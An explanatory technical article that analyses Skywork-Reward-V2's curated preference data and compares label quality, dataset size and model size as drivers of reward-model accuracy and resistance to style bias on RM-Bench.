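A label can be much more reliable when two imperfect sources agree on it. Suppose the public label is right 70% of the time, a reward model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on the right answer in 56% of cases and on the wrong one in 6%, so a label on which they agree is right about 90% of the time. Keeping only those labels means discarding the 38% of pairs on which they disagree.

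If the Denver pair had been in this part of the pool, the gold reward model would ideally have scored B higher, and the pair would have been among the 14 million discarded. The team trained its main models on the remaining 26 million pairs. It also trained an experimental 8-billion-parameter model on those pairs plus the discarded ones with their labels reversed, which raised the average on the seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6, but Liu and colleagues recommend that version for research only.

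### What the extra pairs were worth

The main comparison uses an early version of the collection with 16 million pairs. After each guided round, the team trained reward models on everything gathered so far, with the labels treated in different ways:

- "Original" keeps the public labels.
- "Filtered" leaves out pairs whose labels the annotators or judges rejected.
- "Corrected" adds the rejected pairs back with their labels reversed.
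- "Unguided" accepts a public label if the best reward model agrees with it and sends the other pairs to language-model judges that see no human examples.

The table gives the average score on six tests, since RewardBench 2 did not yet exist.

| Data so far | Original | Filtered | Corrected | Unguided, filtered | Unguided, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed pairs | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
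| After round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| After round 3 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 72.0 | 71.5 |
| After round 5 | 72.5 | 76.8 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| After round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

If the data grew from 80,000 pairs to about a million, it doubled 3.6 times over the eight rounds. Each doubling then added about 0.6 points with the original data, 2.2 with the filtered data and 2.7 with the corrected data. These rates are approximate because filtering removes pairs, so the filtered set was smaller than the original in every round.

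The comparison between the original and corrected data is the most informative because both contain the same prompts and answers, except for pairs that the annotators could not decide. The 10.8-point gap after round 8 must therefore come almost entirely from the labels. WorldPM's experiments with forum votes could not separate the effects of the labels and the text in this way.

Reversing the rejected labels instead of discarding those pairs added four points in the last round. Many of the rejected pairs were therefore useful comparisons with the wrong answer marked as the winner. In the runs without human guidance, reversing the labels made no consistent difference.

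The team then added 12 million more pairs from the automatic stage. With the pairs' public labels, the reward model scored no higher than the initial seed model. Training on the original data had already raised the score to 72.2, so the extra pairs must have undone some of that gain. With curated labels, the score kept rising, and Liu and colleagues report the largest improvement at this point.

The final 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on by far the most data, 26 million pairs. It averages 86.1 on the same six tests, about 7 points more than training on the filtered data achieved after round 8. The data doubled 4.7 times in between, so each doubling added about 1.5 points, down from 2.2 in the guided rounds. This estimate is rough because the final model also used a later version of the data and different training settings. Still, it suggests that curation makes extra pairs more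 useful, but that the gain from each doubling still shrinks as the dataset grows.

### How many public labels were wrong?

To check the automatic stage, the team asked people to judge samples of the pairs that various reward models would keep or reverse.

| Reward model used as a filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two first-generation Skywork models combined | 71% | 60% |
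| Best reward model from the guided rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold together | 86% | 92% |

If the samples are representative, people would disagree with 14% of the labels on the 65% of pairs the team kept, and with 92% of the public labels on the 35% it discarded. Overall, they would reject roughly 41% of the public labels (0.65 × 14% + 0.35 × 92%). That is slightly above the 30 to 40% range at which Shen and colleagues, who flipped labels at random, found that accuracy began to suffer noticeably.

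Random errors on this scale would make public pairs much less valuable, but not worthless. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, a weak pattern in people's preferences appears 1 − 2*e* times as strong, and detecting it takes 1 / (1 − 2*e*)² times as many pairs. That factor is about 31 at an error rate of 41% and about 1.9 at 14%, so one curated pair would be worth about 16 uncurated ones, and the 12 million uncurated pairs would have been worth about 750,000 curated ones. The guided rounds gained eight points from fewer than a million filtered pairs, so the uncurated pairs should have produced a clear improvement. They produced none, which suggests that many of the errors were systematic. If the judges behind the public labels shared a taste for long answers, for example, extra pairs would train the reward model to favor long answers more strongly.

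The human checks fit this explanation. People agreed with 92% of the reversed labels and 86% of the kept ones. If the errors of the public labels and the reward models were unrelated, and the public labels were right more often than not, the kept labels would be more reliable, because the original judge and the reward models agree on them. A likely reason they weren't is that the public labels and the reward models share some biases. When both favour a polished but wrong answer, the error stays in the data. The Denver pair would keep its wrong label if the gold and best reward models also overrated formatting.

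The gold reward model agreed with people more often than the best reward model did, although it had learned from far fewer pairs. This may be partly because it learned from the same kind of human judgments that the check used. Even so, the older Skywork models would have corrected labels poorly. People agreed with only 60% of the reversals those models would have made, not much better than chance.

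### Which part of the human work helped?

The team also compared three levels of help for annotators in the first guided round. The same annotators labelled a similar set of pairs at each level, and the team added each set to the filtered seed data.

| What the annotators could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No added labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
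| The same, plus the descriptions | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The 0.4-point gain from plain labelling is smaller than the 0.6-point spread between the three sets before relabelling, so there is little evidence that unaided human judgement helped. About two thirds of the total gain came with the full protocol, which let annotators look things up and test code. In the Denver example, an annotator who did not know how altitude affects boiling might well have preferred the longer answer too.

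Another test in the same round compared human and automatic labelling. Human curation improved the score by 2.3 points, while language-model judges without human examples improved it by 0.1. Showing the judges similar gold pairs added another 0.9 points. The paper has two estimates of the benefit of human curation, 2.3 and 3.2 points, which suggests that each is uncertain by about a point.

These tests cover one round because repeating the whole pipeline for every variant would have taken too long. Small differences could grow over several rounds, since each round's reward model helps choose the next round's data. The filtered data with human guidance led the unguided version by 2.5 points after round 1 and by 4.8 after round 8. That comparison shows the combined effect of human guidance but not each component's contribution. The team never ran the unguided version through the automatic stage.

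Liu and colleagues also relabelled the gold set in different ways and compared the results with the gold labels.

| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison is biased toward the combined methods, because the annotators who made the gold labels had also used language models. An unaided person who disagrees with a gold label may be wrong, or may not have seen the evidence that the original annotator looked up. The table is therefore better evidence that the guided judges reproduce the team's standard than that they judge better than people.

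### Does the curated data simply resemble the tests?

Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. In the whole collection, about 75% of pairs are objective and 74% have low controversy. Liu and colleagues looked through several test sets and found that the pairs in them also tend to have a clear winner. Part of the improvement could therefore come from training on the same kind of comparison the tests use, even though the team removed pairs that shared long strings of words with test prompts.

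The original and corrected data consist of nearly the same pairs, so the selection of pairs can't explain the 10.8-point gap between them. The labelling standard might explain some of it. The annotation guidelines favour correct answers over polished ones, as do RM-Bench and JudgeBench, so relabelling brings the training data closer to those tests. For a developer who wants correct answers, this is a real improvement. It is weaker evidence about preferences on which reasonable people differ, and the team acknowledges that its structured guidelines may miss minority views.

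Results on Chatbot Arena votes are some evidence that the benefit extends beyond clear-cut pairs. The final Llama model matched 77.3% of the Arena votes in PPE Preference, whereas the Skywork team's reward model trained on 100,000 Arena votes matched 69.4%. The curated collection was more useful than a large set of votes from the same source as the test, though it may also include Arena votes.

All of these results come from one team. A version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, but peer review doesn't replicate results. The project's public code page lists the eight trained models but no dataset, and readers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face have asked the team to release the preference pairs. Without that data, other groups can test the finished reward models but can't retrain them with one curation step removed.

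*HelpSteer3-Preference*, from another group, supports parts of the approach. Reward models trained on its more than 40,000 human-labelled samples scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above earlier results. Skywork's Qwen3-8B model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scored nearly the same, at 82.6% and 73.4%. However, when the Skywork team trained its own reward model on HelpSteer3, that model scored only 70.4% and 62.7%. The base model and training method must therefore account for much of the HelpSteer3 result, so it isn't a clean test of careful labelling.

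In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues also combine labels from language models with selected labels from a trusted source, because they consider purely AI-generated labels unreliable. They use the combined labels to train assistants directly, so their work supports the general strategy more than the specific gains Skywork reports.

### Is quality partly knowledge from larger models?

Many of the judges were far larger than the reward models trained on their labels. The early group included Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Llama-3.3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the largest Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Later groups included models that could search the web. Training a small model on the outputs of larger ones, known as distillation, can give the small model knowledge it did not get from its own pretraining.

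To see how much the judges knew, the team combined all of them into a single judge and scored it on the seven tests.

| Test | Combined judges | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama) | Difference for the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 89.6 | 83.4 | −6.2 |
| JudgeBench | 87.8 | 80.0 | −7.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 83.2 | 84.1 | +0.9 |
| PPE Preference | 75.7 | 77.3 | +1.6 |
| RewardBench | 93.9 | 96.4 | +2.5 |
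| RMB | 82.6 | 86.4 | +3.8 |
| RM-Bench | 89.0 | 92.8 | +3.8 |
| Average | 86.0 | 85.7 | −0.3 |

The averages are almost the same, with the reward model's score rounded to 85.8 in the paper's main results. The judges lead on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, where it helps to work through a problem before answering, while the reward model leads on the other five tests, including both that are based on general preferences. This is roughly what one would expect if the small model had absorbed much of the judges' knowledge without their ability to reason in writing, and had also learned the annotators' standard. Liu and colleagues describe the process as "distilling knowledge from LLMs".

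The combined judge may be stronger than the judges that labelled the training data. The paper's list includes GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a month after Skywork released its reward models. The near-tie therefore doesn't show that the small model matches the judges that labelled its data.

The unguided runs are the main evidence that distillation alone doesn't explain the results. If the judges' knowledge were enough, their labels should have worked without human examples, but the score stalled at around 74. However, those runs were a weak test of the judges, because the team consulted them only when the best reward model disagreed with a public label. Any error that the reward model shared with the public data therefore entered the training data unchecked. Public pairs are also often more ambiguous than test pairs, which may explain why judges that score 86.0 on the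 tests agreed with only 75% of the objective gold labels.

With the gold examples and human curation, the judges' agreement on objective pairs rose from 75% to 93%. The human examples seem to have helped by showing which standard to apply, while most of the knowledge probably came from the larger models. Examples about eggs in La Paz, for instance, don't give a judge the boiling point of water in Denver, but they do show that a correct figure should outweigh a tidy layout.

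The human labels also contain knowledge from language models, so the two sources aren't fully separate. To save time, Liu and colleagues had language models mark the answers in objective pairs as correct or incorrect before annotators saw them. The team considers language models more reliable than human annotators on mathematics and coding problems, which may lie outside an annotator's expertise. Some of the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol therefore probably comes from language models' knowledge passed on through the annotators.

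A direct test would repeat the guided rounds with judges no larger than the reward model and with annotators who could use search engines but not language models. If most of the gain remained, "quality" would mainly mean consistent labels. If the gain disappeared, much of the curated pairs' value would come from the models that helped label them. The answer matters most to developers of the largest models, who have no stronger judge to learn from and would have to rely on human expertise, web searches and running code.

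## Can better data make up for a smaller model or a smaller dataset?

When Liu and colleagues at Skywork corrected the labels on nearly the same pairs, their reward model gained 10.8 points. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in the Qwen3 series added 8.4. Results like these suggest that data quality matters more than scale. This could mean that, in a model of a given size, good pairs beat a larger number of poor ones. It could also mean that a small model with good pairs beats a large model without them, or that good pairs make a large model unnecessary. Each claim is stronger than the one before and has weaker evidence.

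### The same model and the same number of pairs

Before choosing StackExchange for WorldPM, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. They also trained it on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone.

| Test | StackExchange | Its mathematics board | Quora | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 55.1 |
| PPE Correctness | 62.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 59.4 |
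| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 66.1 | 59.5 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 69.0 | 77.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 |

The last row excludes RM-Bench's style comparisons, so it isn't comparable with RM-Bench scores from other papers. Within that row, StackExchange leads the other two forums by almost 12 points. Going from 800,000 to 2 million StackExchange pairs added only 1.5 points, so the choice of forum affected the score far more than the extra data did.

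Subject matter doesn't explain the gap. Reddit is closer to everyday chat than a mathematics board is, yet the Reddit model agreed with Chatbot Arena voters only 55.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the mathematics model. The mathematics pairs did give a small advantage on RM-Bench, where mathematics is one of four equally weighted domains. It may matter more that StackExchange voters usually reward answers that solve the asker's problem, whereas a joke or an early comment can do well on Reddit. This is a guess, because the forums also differ in the length and style of their answers.

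Wang and colleagues call StackExchange the highest-quality source because models trained on it score highest. This defines quality by results, so a developer can't use it to choose a source in advance.

In the RM-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues compared four 13-billion-parameter reward models from the Tulu 2.5 family, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset. They also tested language models trained on the same datasets with direct preference optimisation. An answer's score from one of these models depends on how much more likely the model is to write it than it was before that training.

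| Training data | Reward model on RM-Bench | Direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 |

The order is the same in both columns, so it isn't specific to one training method. HH-RLHF ranks first, which is surprising because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled its helpfulness data on only about 63% of comparisons. Its harmlessness comparisons may have helped, because safety makes up a quarter of the RM-Bench average. A dataset with many doubtful labels can still be the best choice if it covers situations that the others leave out.

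### Few careful pairs or many ordinary ones?

HelpSteer2 is a much smaller dataset with unusually careful labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) adds preferences to its existing ratings. Three to five annotators chose the better answer in each pair and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. For each pair, the team kept the three verdicts closest to each other. It dropped 10% of the pairs because even those three differed too much, and another 22% because they averaged out to no preference. This left 7,118 of roughly 10,000 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

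Agreement between the annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Discarding the pairs they disagreed on raises this figure almost automatically, so the increase is better evidence that the remaining pairs are clear-cut than that the annotators were right.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 94.1 on RewardBench and led more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. The next best was the 27-billion-parameter model from *Skywork-Reward*, which scored 93.8 after training on 80,000 pairs. Both training sets are much smaller than the 700,000 pairs used to train ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 90.4.

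An earlier Nvidia experiment, which the same paper cites, trained Llama-3-70B on different preference datasets. The model scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's Chat Hard section when trained on HH-RLHF, Open Assistant or the first HelpSteer dataset, but above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2. Shen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored below 55% on the same section after training on HH-RLHF, so a model ten times larger and a generation newer did only a little better with the same data. This is some of the clearest evidence that a large base model can't always make up for a poor dataset.

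These results don't show that 7,000 good pairs are enough, though. The Nvidia model also owed part of its score to the training method. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the same base model scored 91.5, behind Skywork's. The team then multiplied the loss for each pair by the strength of the annotators' preference, *m*, which is 1, 2 or 3:

loss = −*m* log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

That raised the score to 92.7. Starting from a model already trained to predict the annotators' helpfulness ratings raised it to 93.7. Moving the model's weights further in the direction that preference training had moved them raised it to 94.1.

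The Nvidia model's lead also didn't carry over to later tests. Liu and colleagues at Skywork report that it scored 93.9 on RewardBench but averaged 67.8 on the other six tests, for an overall average of 71.6. Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 on all seven.

Size may have contributed more to the Nvidia result than accounts focused on its small dataset suggest. When the Skywork team trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 alone, it averaged only 63.6, compared with 68.7 for ArmoRM's 700,000-pair mixture. If the HelpSteer2 run used an 8-billion-parameter model, as seems likely, then the Nvidia model scored eight points higher because of its size and training method. The comparison with ArmoRM's mixture slightly understates HelpSteer2's value, because one pass over so few pairs gives a model only about 30 updates. But in WorldPM's experiments, too, models trained on a larger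 dataset, the roughly 849,000 RLHFlow pairs, beat models trained on HelpSteer2. Their lead on objective tests was 5.1 points at 7 billion parameters and 8.4 at 72 billion.

For a model of fixed size, label quality therefore matters more than quantity mainly when the extra pairs are poorly labeled. A much larger set of reasonably good labels can still beat a smaller set of careful ones.

How good a training set's labels appear also depends on who labelled the test. The Nvidia team examined why its model scored 85.7 on Chat Hard while Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored 91.4. The gap was at most 2.2 points on the three subsets labelled by people, but ranged from 10.8 to 19.2 points on the three labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training set includes OffsetBias pairs that GPT-4 judged, so its labels may simply have matched the GPT-4-labelled subsets better.

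### Can a small model beat one with 70 billion parameters?

Liu and colleagues at Skywork report that their 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on their curated data, scores higher on average than INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, previously the best open reward model in their comparison.

| Test | Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | INF-ORM, 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB | 78.1 | 70.5 | +7.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 70.5 | 64.4 | +6.1 |
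| PPE Preference | 67.6 | 64.2 | +3.4 |
| RM-Bench | 78.7 | 75.4 | +3.3 |
| JudgeBench | 72.9 | 70.2 | +2.7 |
| RewardBench | 90.3 | 95.1 | −4.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 68.3 | 76.5 | −8.2 |
| Average | 75.2 | 73.8 | +1.4 |

Most of the gap between the small and large models on RewardBench 2 comes from Ties, where the small model scored 48.7 and the large one 86.2. The small model also trailed by 8.3 points on Factuality and 7.3 on Safety. Ties and Factuality are also the domains that improved most with size among the Qwen3 models, so curated data did not fully make up for the small model's size.

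The two models also had very different training data. Yang, Qu and Tan (2024) trained the 70-billion-parameter model, described in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, on Skywork's earlier set of 80,000 pairs. Skywork had drawn the first version of that set from HelpSteer2, OffsetBias, the safety dataset WildGuard and the Magpie collections of machine-written answers. Yang, Qu and Tan had GPT-4o rate how much better each chosen answer was and gave the clearest wins ten times the weight of the narrowest. They also enlarged the output layer and averaged the weights of two trained models. They report scores only from RewardBench, one of the two tests on which their model keeps its lead.

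The 1.7-billion-parameter model learned from 26 million pairs, about 325 times as many as the larger model. Better data and far more of it therefore made up for the smaller size, but the average doesn't show how much of the win is due to quality. The two also have different base models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1.

Sticking to Llama 3.1 removes that last difference and shows which experiment is missing.

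| Base model | 80,000 earlier pairs | 26 million curated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 69.1 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 73.8 | Not trained |

Switching from the earlier pairs to the new data added 16.7 points at 8 billion parameters. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters on the earlier pairs added 4.7, though Yang, Qu and Tan's changes to the method may have contributed to that gain. The Skywork team didn't train a 70-billion-parameter model on the new data because of the cost, and outsiders can't because they don't have the pairs.

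Comparisons within other model families give similar results, though the new data helped less. Gemma-2-2B trained on the curated pairs averaged 74.0, while Skywork's Gemma-2-27B, trained on the earlier pairs, averaged 71.2. This comparison is fairer than Qwen3 against Llama because both models are from the same family. An older reward model from another team, also based on Gemma-2-2B, averaged 65.8, so the new data added about eight points at that size, half the gain for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.2-3B beat INF-ORM with 77.1, but Llama-3.2-1B (72.3) and Qwen3-0.6B (70.9) did not, so there is a limit to how small the model can be.

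The 80,000 earlier pairs offer a better test of quality alone, because Skywork used them as the seed set for its curation and measured the effect of relabelling them. On six tests, excluding RewardBench 2, a reward model scored 70.0 when trained on the original labels and 73.0 when trained on the corrected ones. INF-ORM averages 73.3 on the same six tests. If Skywork's runs used Llama-3.1-8B, relabelling nearly the same pairs made up for almost all of the difference between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The estimate rests on single runs, but it is the only comparison of data quality and model size in these papers that keeps the number of pairs nearly constant.

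Liu and colleagues also report that an 8-billion-parameter model outscored the larger INF-ORM after training on 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of an early mixture of 16 million. This happened partway through a single training run, and it shows that the model didn't need millions of pairs to get that far. But the labels depended on the whole curation pipeline, so the result doesn't show that a developer could stop collecting at 290,000.

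### What is curation worth in parameters?

The benefit of curation can be converted into an equivalent increase in model size only if each doubling of size adds the same number of points. If curation adds *G* points and each doubling adds *g*, then curation is equivalent to *G* / *g* doublings, or a model 2^(*G*/*g*) times as large.

For Skywork's corrected labels, *G* = 10.8. That figure leaves out RewardBench 2, so the gain per doubling of model size should too. Without that test, the Qwen3 models gained 6.9 points over 3.7 doublings in size, or 1.84 per doubling. Curation would then match the gain from 10.8 / 1.84 = 5.9 doublings, or a model about 58 times as large.

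Other reasonable choices of *g* give wildly different answers.

| Where the rate comes from | Points per doubling | Doublings equal to 10.8 points | Equivalent increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 1.7B | 2.53 | 4.3 | 19 times |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | 1.84 | 5.9 | 58 times |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B, on the earlier pairs | 1.48 | 7.3 | 160 times |
| Qwen3, 4B to 8B | 1.22 | 8.9 | 470 times |

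At these rates, matching the 8-billion-parameter model without curated data would take a model with between 150 billion and 3.8 trillion parameters. The range is wide because the rate is in the exponent, so halving it squares the ratio between the two model sizes. The gain per doubling also shrinks as models grow, so a rate measured below 8 billion parameters is weak evidence for the gain at several hundred billion. Using only the 6.8-point gain from the filtered pairs would lower the middle estimate from 58 times the model's size to 13 times.

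A bigger problem is that the Qwen3 rates come from models trained on curated pairs, while the calculation estimates how much a larger size would help a model trained on the original labels. If those labels consistently favour long answers, a larger model may learn that preference more accurately, in which case no increase in size would close the gap. But a larger model may also retain more of what it learned in pretraining and be less affected by the bad labels. The Tulu 2.5 models showed this pattern on RM-Bench, where the choice of training data mattered much less at 70 billion parameters than at 13 billion.

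The conversion also assumes that the benefits of data and size simply add up, which they didn't in the WorldPM experiments. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters added 2.4 points on objective tests with HelpSteer2 labels and 5.7 with the RLHFlow pairs. The better dataset increased the gain from size there but reduced it in the Tulu models. The conversion is therefore a fair way to express the large effect of curation on one 8-billion-parameter model, but not a sound basis for choosing between labels and parameters.

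### Does good data make size unnecessary?

These results don't support the claim that good enough data removes the need for a large model. Skywork's Qwen3 and Llama models were all trained on the same curated pairs, and the average score still rose with every increase in size. Liu and colleagues say that larger base models would bring greater gains.

Scores on Ties suggest that good data doesn't remove all of the advantage of size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 81.2, and the experimental version with the reversed pairs scored 83.9. INF-ORM scored 86.2 with its 80,000 older pairs, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 88.3. Ties has only 102 prompts, so the gaps are uncertain, but they all favour the larger models.

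On factuality, by contrast, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on curated data scored 84.6, ahead of both 70-billion-parameter models (74.1 and 81.3). So a smaller model can do well even in the domain that seems to depend most on stored knowledge. Perhaps 8 billion parameters can hold enough facts for this test, but the models didn't learn to use them from the older preference data.

Parameter count is also a crude measure of how useful a model is. The Nvidia team found in early trials that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was a better starting point than Nemotron-4-340B, which has almost five times as many parameters. Whatever the preference data, a developer may gain more by replacing an old base model with a newer one than by choosing a larger one. Large models can also help without serving as the reward model, as Skywork's judges did during labelling.

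In practice, a developer may prefer a small model with good data even if a large one would be slightly more accurate, because the developer buys the labels once but a larger model uses more computation every time it scores an answer. A 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly nine times as much computation per answer as one with 8 billion. Liu and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of labelling would let an 8-billion-parameter model match INF-ORM. One of their plans spends the whole sum on 100,000 human labels at 50 cents each. The other spends half on 50,000 human labels and half on 500,000 guided machine labels at 5 cents each, but it also includes several million automatic checks at a cent each, which would put it tens of thousands of dollars over budget.

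## Do size and data make reward models harder to fool?

The Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style, directly measure how easily presentation fools a reward model. This matters because an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, and headings and extra length are much easier to add than correct facts.

### Why a reward model can do worse than guessing

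One RM-Bench prompt is a request for a Python function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so 14.5 should become 15. The concise version of the correct answer is little more than the code. The most elaborate version of the wrong answer has a numbered list of steps, which includes the false claim that Python's built-in rounding function already treats halves this way. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so the program returns 14. To get this pair right, a reward model has to detect the error and give it more weight than the tidy explanation.

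A reward model that judged only by length and formatting would get every Hard pair wrong. Most reward models respond to both content and style, and a simple formula shows how the two combine. Suppose the correct answer's lead on content varies between pairs along a bell curve. Let *m* be the average lead, measured in standard deviations of that curve. Style adds a fixed amount *s* to the lead on Easy pairs and subtracts it on Hard pairs. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, then

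Easy = Φ(*m* + *s*), Normal = Φ(*m*), Hard = Φ(*m* − *s*)

Hard accuracy falls below 50% whenever style counts for more than content (*s* > *m*). The papers report only the three accuracies, which are enough to estimate *m* from Normal and *s* from the difference between Easy and Hard. The formula is a simplification, because each accuracy averages several domains and styles. Still, for every model in the two tables below, it predicts Normal accuracy from Easy and Hard to within three points.

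A high Hard score doesn't prove good judgement either. In the RM-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues report that SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on Hard, the highest in their top twenty, but only 57.5% on Easy. The model apparently favours plain answers, so its *s* is negative.

### Larger models on the same older pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) ran the best test of size alone in *Patterning in Practice*. They trained Gemma 2 models of three sizes and Llama-3.1-8B on the second version of Skywork's 80,000-pair set, with five runs each. The table also includes two published models trained on the same pairs, with scores from the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper.

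| Trained on the older Skywork pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content, *m* | Style, *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 85.8 | 67.2 | 41.5 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 87.7 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2, 27B, Skywork's own | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 86.2 | 71.5 | 46.6 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1, 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

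Making Gemma 2 more than 13 times larger raised Hard accuracy by 2.8 points, or about 0.7 per doubling. The increase is too large to be noise between runs, but the biggest model still scored below 50%. Skywork's own 27-billion-parameter model scored no higher than the 9-billion-parameter one. Across the Gemma 2 sizes, RewardBench 2 accuracy rose from 71.5% to 79.4%, so the larger models were better judges in general without being much harder to fool. The learning rate differed between sizes, which may have affected the results slightly.

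INF-ORM does better on Hard, but the last two columns suggest that this is because it recognises correct answers more often. Its *s* is about the same as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's, so on these pairs the larger model was better at judging content but no less influenced by style.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork also list their own 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these pairs, which scored 70.5% on Easy, 74.2% on Normal and 49.3% on Hard. These scores look odd because a model that scores elaborate answers higher should do best on Easy, and one that scores them lower should do best on Hard, but this one does best on Normal. The formula gives about 60% on Normal from the other two scores, 14 points below the reported score. Wang and colleagues got 86.2% on Easy when they trained the same base model on the same pairs, so the published 70.5% may be an error. If the true value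 is close to 86%, the model's average over the seven tests is about 69.8, not 69.1.

Evidence from models trained on other data is more mixed. In the RM-Bench paper, the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2-Reward scored 45.1% on Hard comparisons and the 20-billion-parameter version scored 50.7%, while the Normal score rose by less than a point. That suggests the larger model was less influenced by style. But Skywork's paper gives the larger model 62.8% on the same Hard comparisons, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

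Training data can matter even when model size is fixed. Two 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2.5 models have almost the same RM-Bench average, but the one trained on UltraFeedback scores 45.4% on Hard, while the one trained on a mixture of preference datasets scores 50.7%. RM-Bench can miss some biases. Liu and colleagues noticed that the 13-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback strongly prefers bare code to code with an explanation, a bias that none of the test's three styles measures.

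The largest model in these comparisons, Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, scores 56.1% on Hard. Its Normal score is about the same as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma models' scores, so its advantage on Hard comes from style affecting its scores less (an *s* of 0.36). Size does not clearly explain this, because ArmoRM scores 55.8% on Hard with only 8 billion parameters. Nemotron also scores correctness and verbosity separately, but when Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores, the correctness score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety domain.

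### What changes with curated pairs

All the Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on the 26 million curated pairs, and the experimental model in the last row was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

| Trained on the curated pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content, *m* | Style, *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 93.0 | 83.4 | 59.7 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
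| Qwen3, 4B | 92.1 | 84.7 | 67.9 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 91.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, with reversed pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 1.87 | 0.23 |

The smallest model scores slightly higher on Hard than the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model beats Nemotron, which is 200 times larger. Size also helps much more here. The Qwen3 models gain 15.3 points on Hard over 3.7 doublings in size, or about 4.1 per doubling, compared with 0.7 for Gemma 2 on the older pairs. The base models also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

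The smallest curated models favour style nearly as much as the models trained on the older pairs. They do better on Hard mainly because they judge content better. The value of *s* falls clearly only from about 3 billion parameters upward. One plausible explanation is that Skywork's annotators put correctness ahead of polish, so their labels penalise reliance on style, but a small model often can't tell which answer is correct and falls back on length. A larger model is better able to use correctness instead. When the labels reward style, as some of the older ones may, training does less to reduce a larger model's reliance on it.

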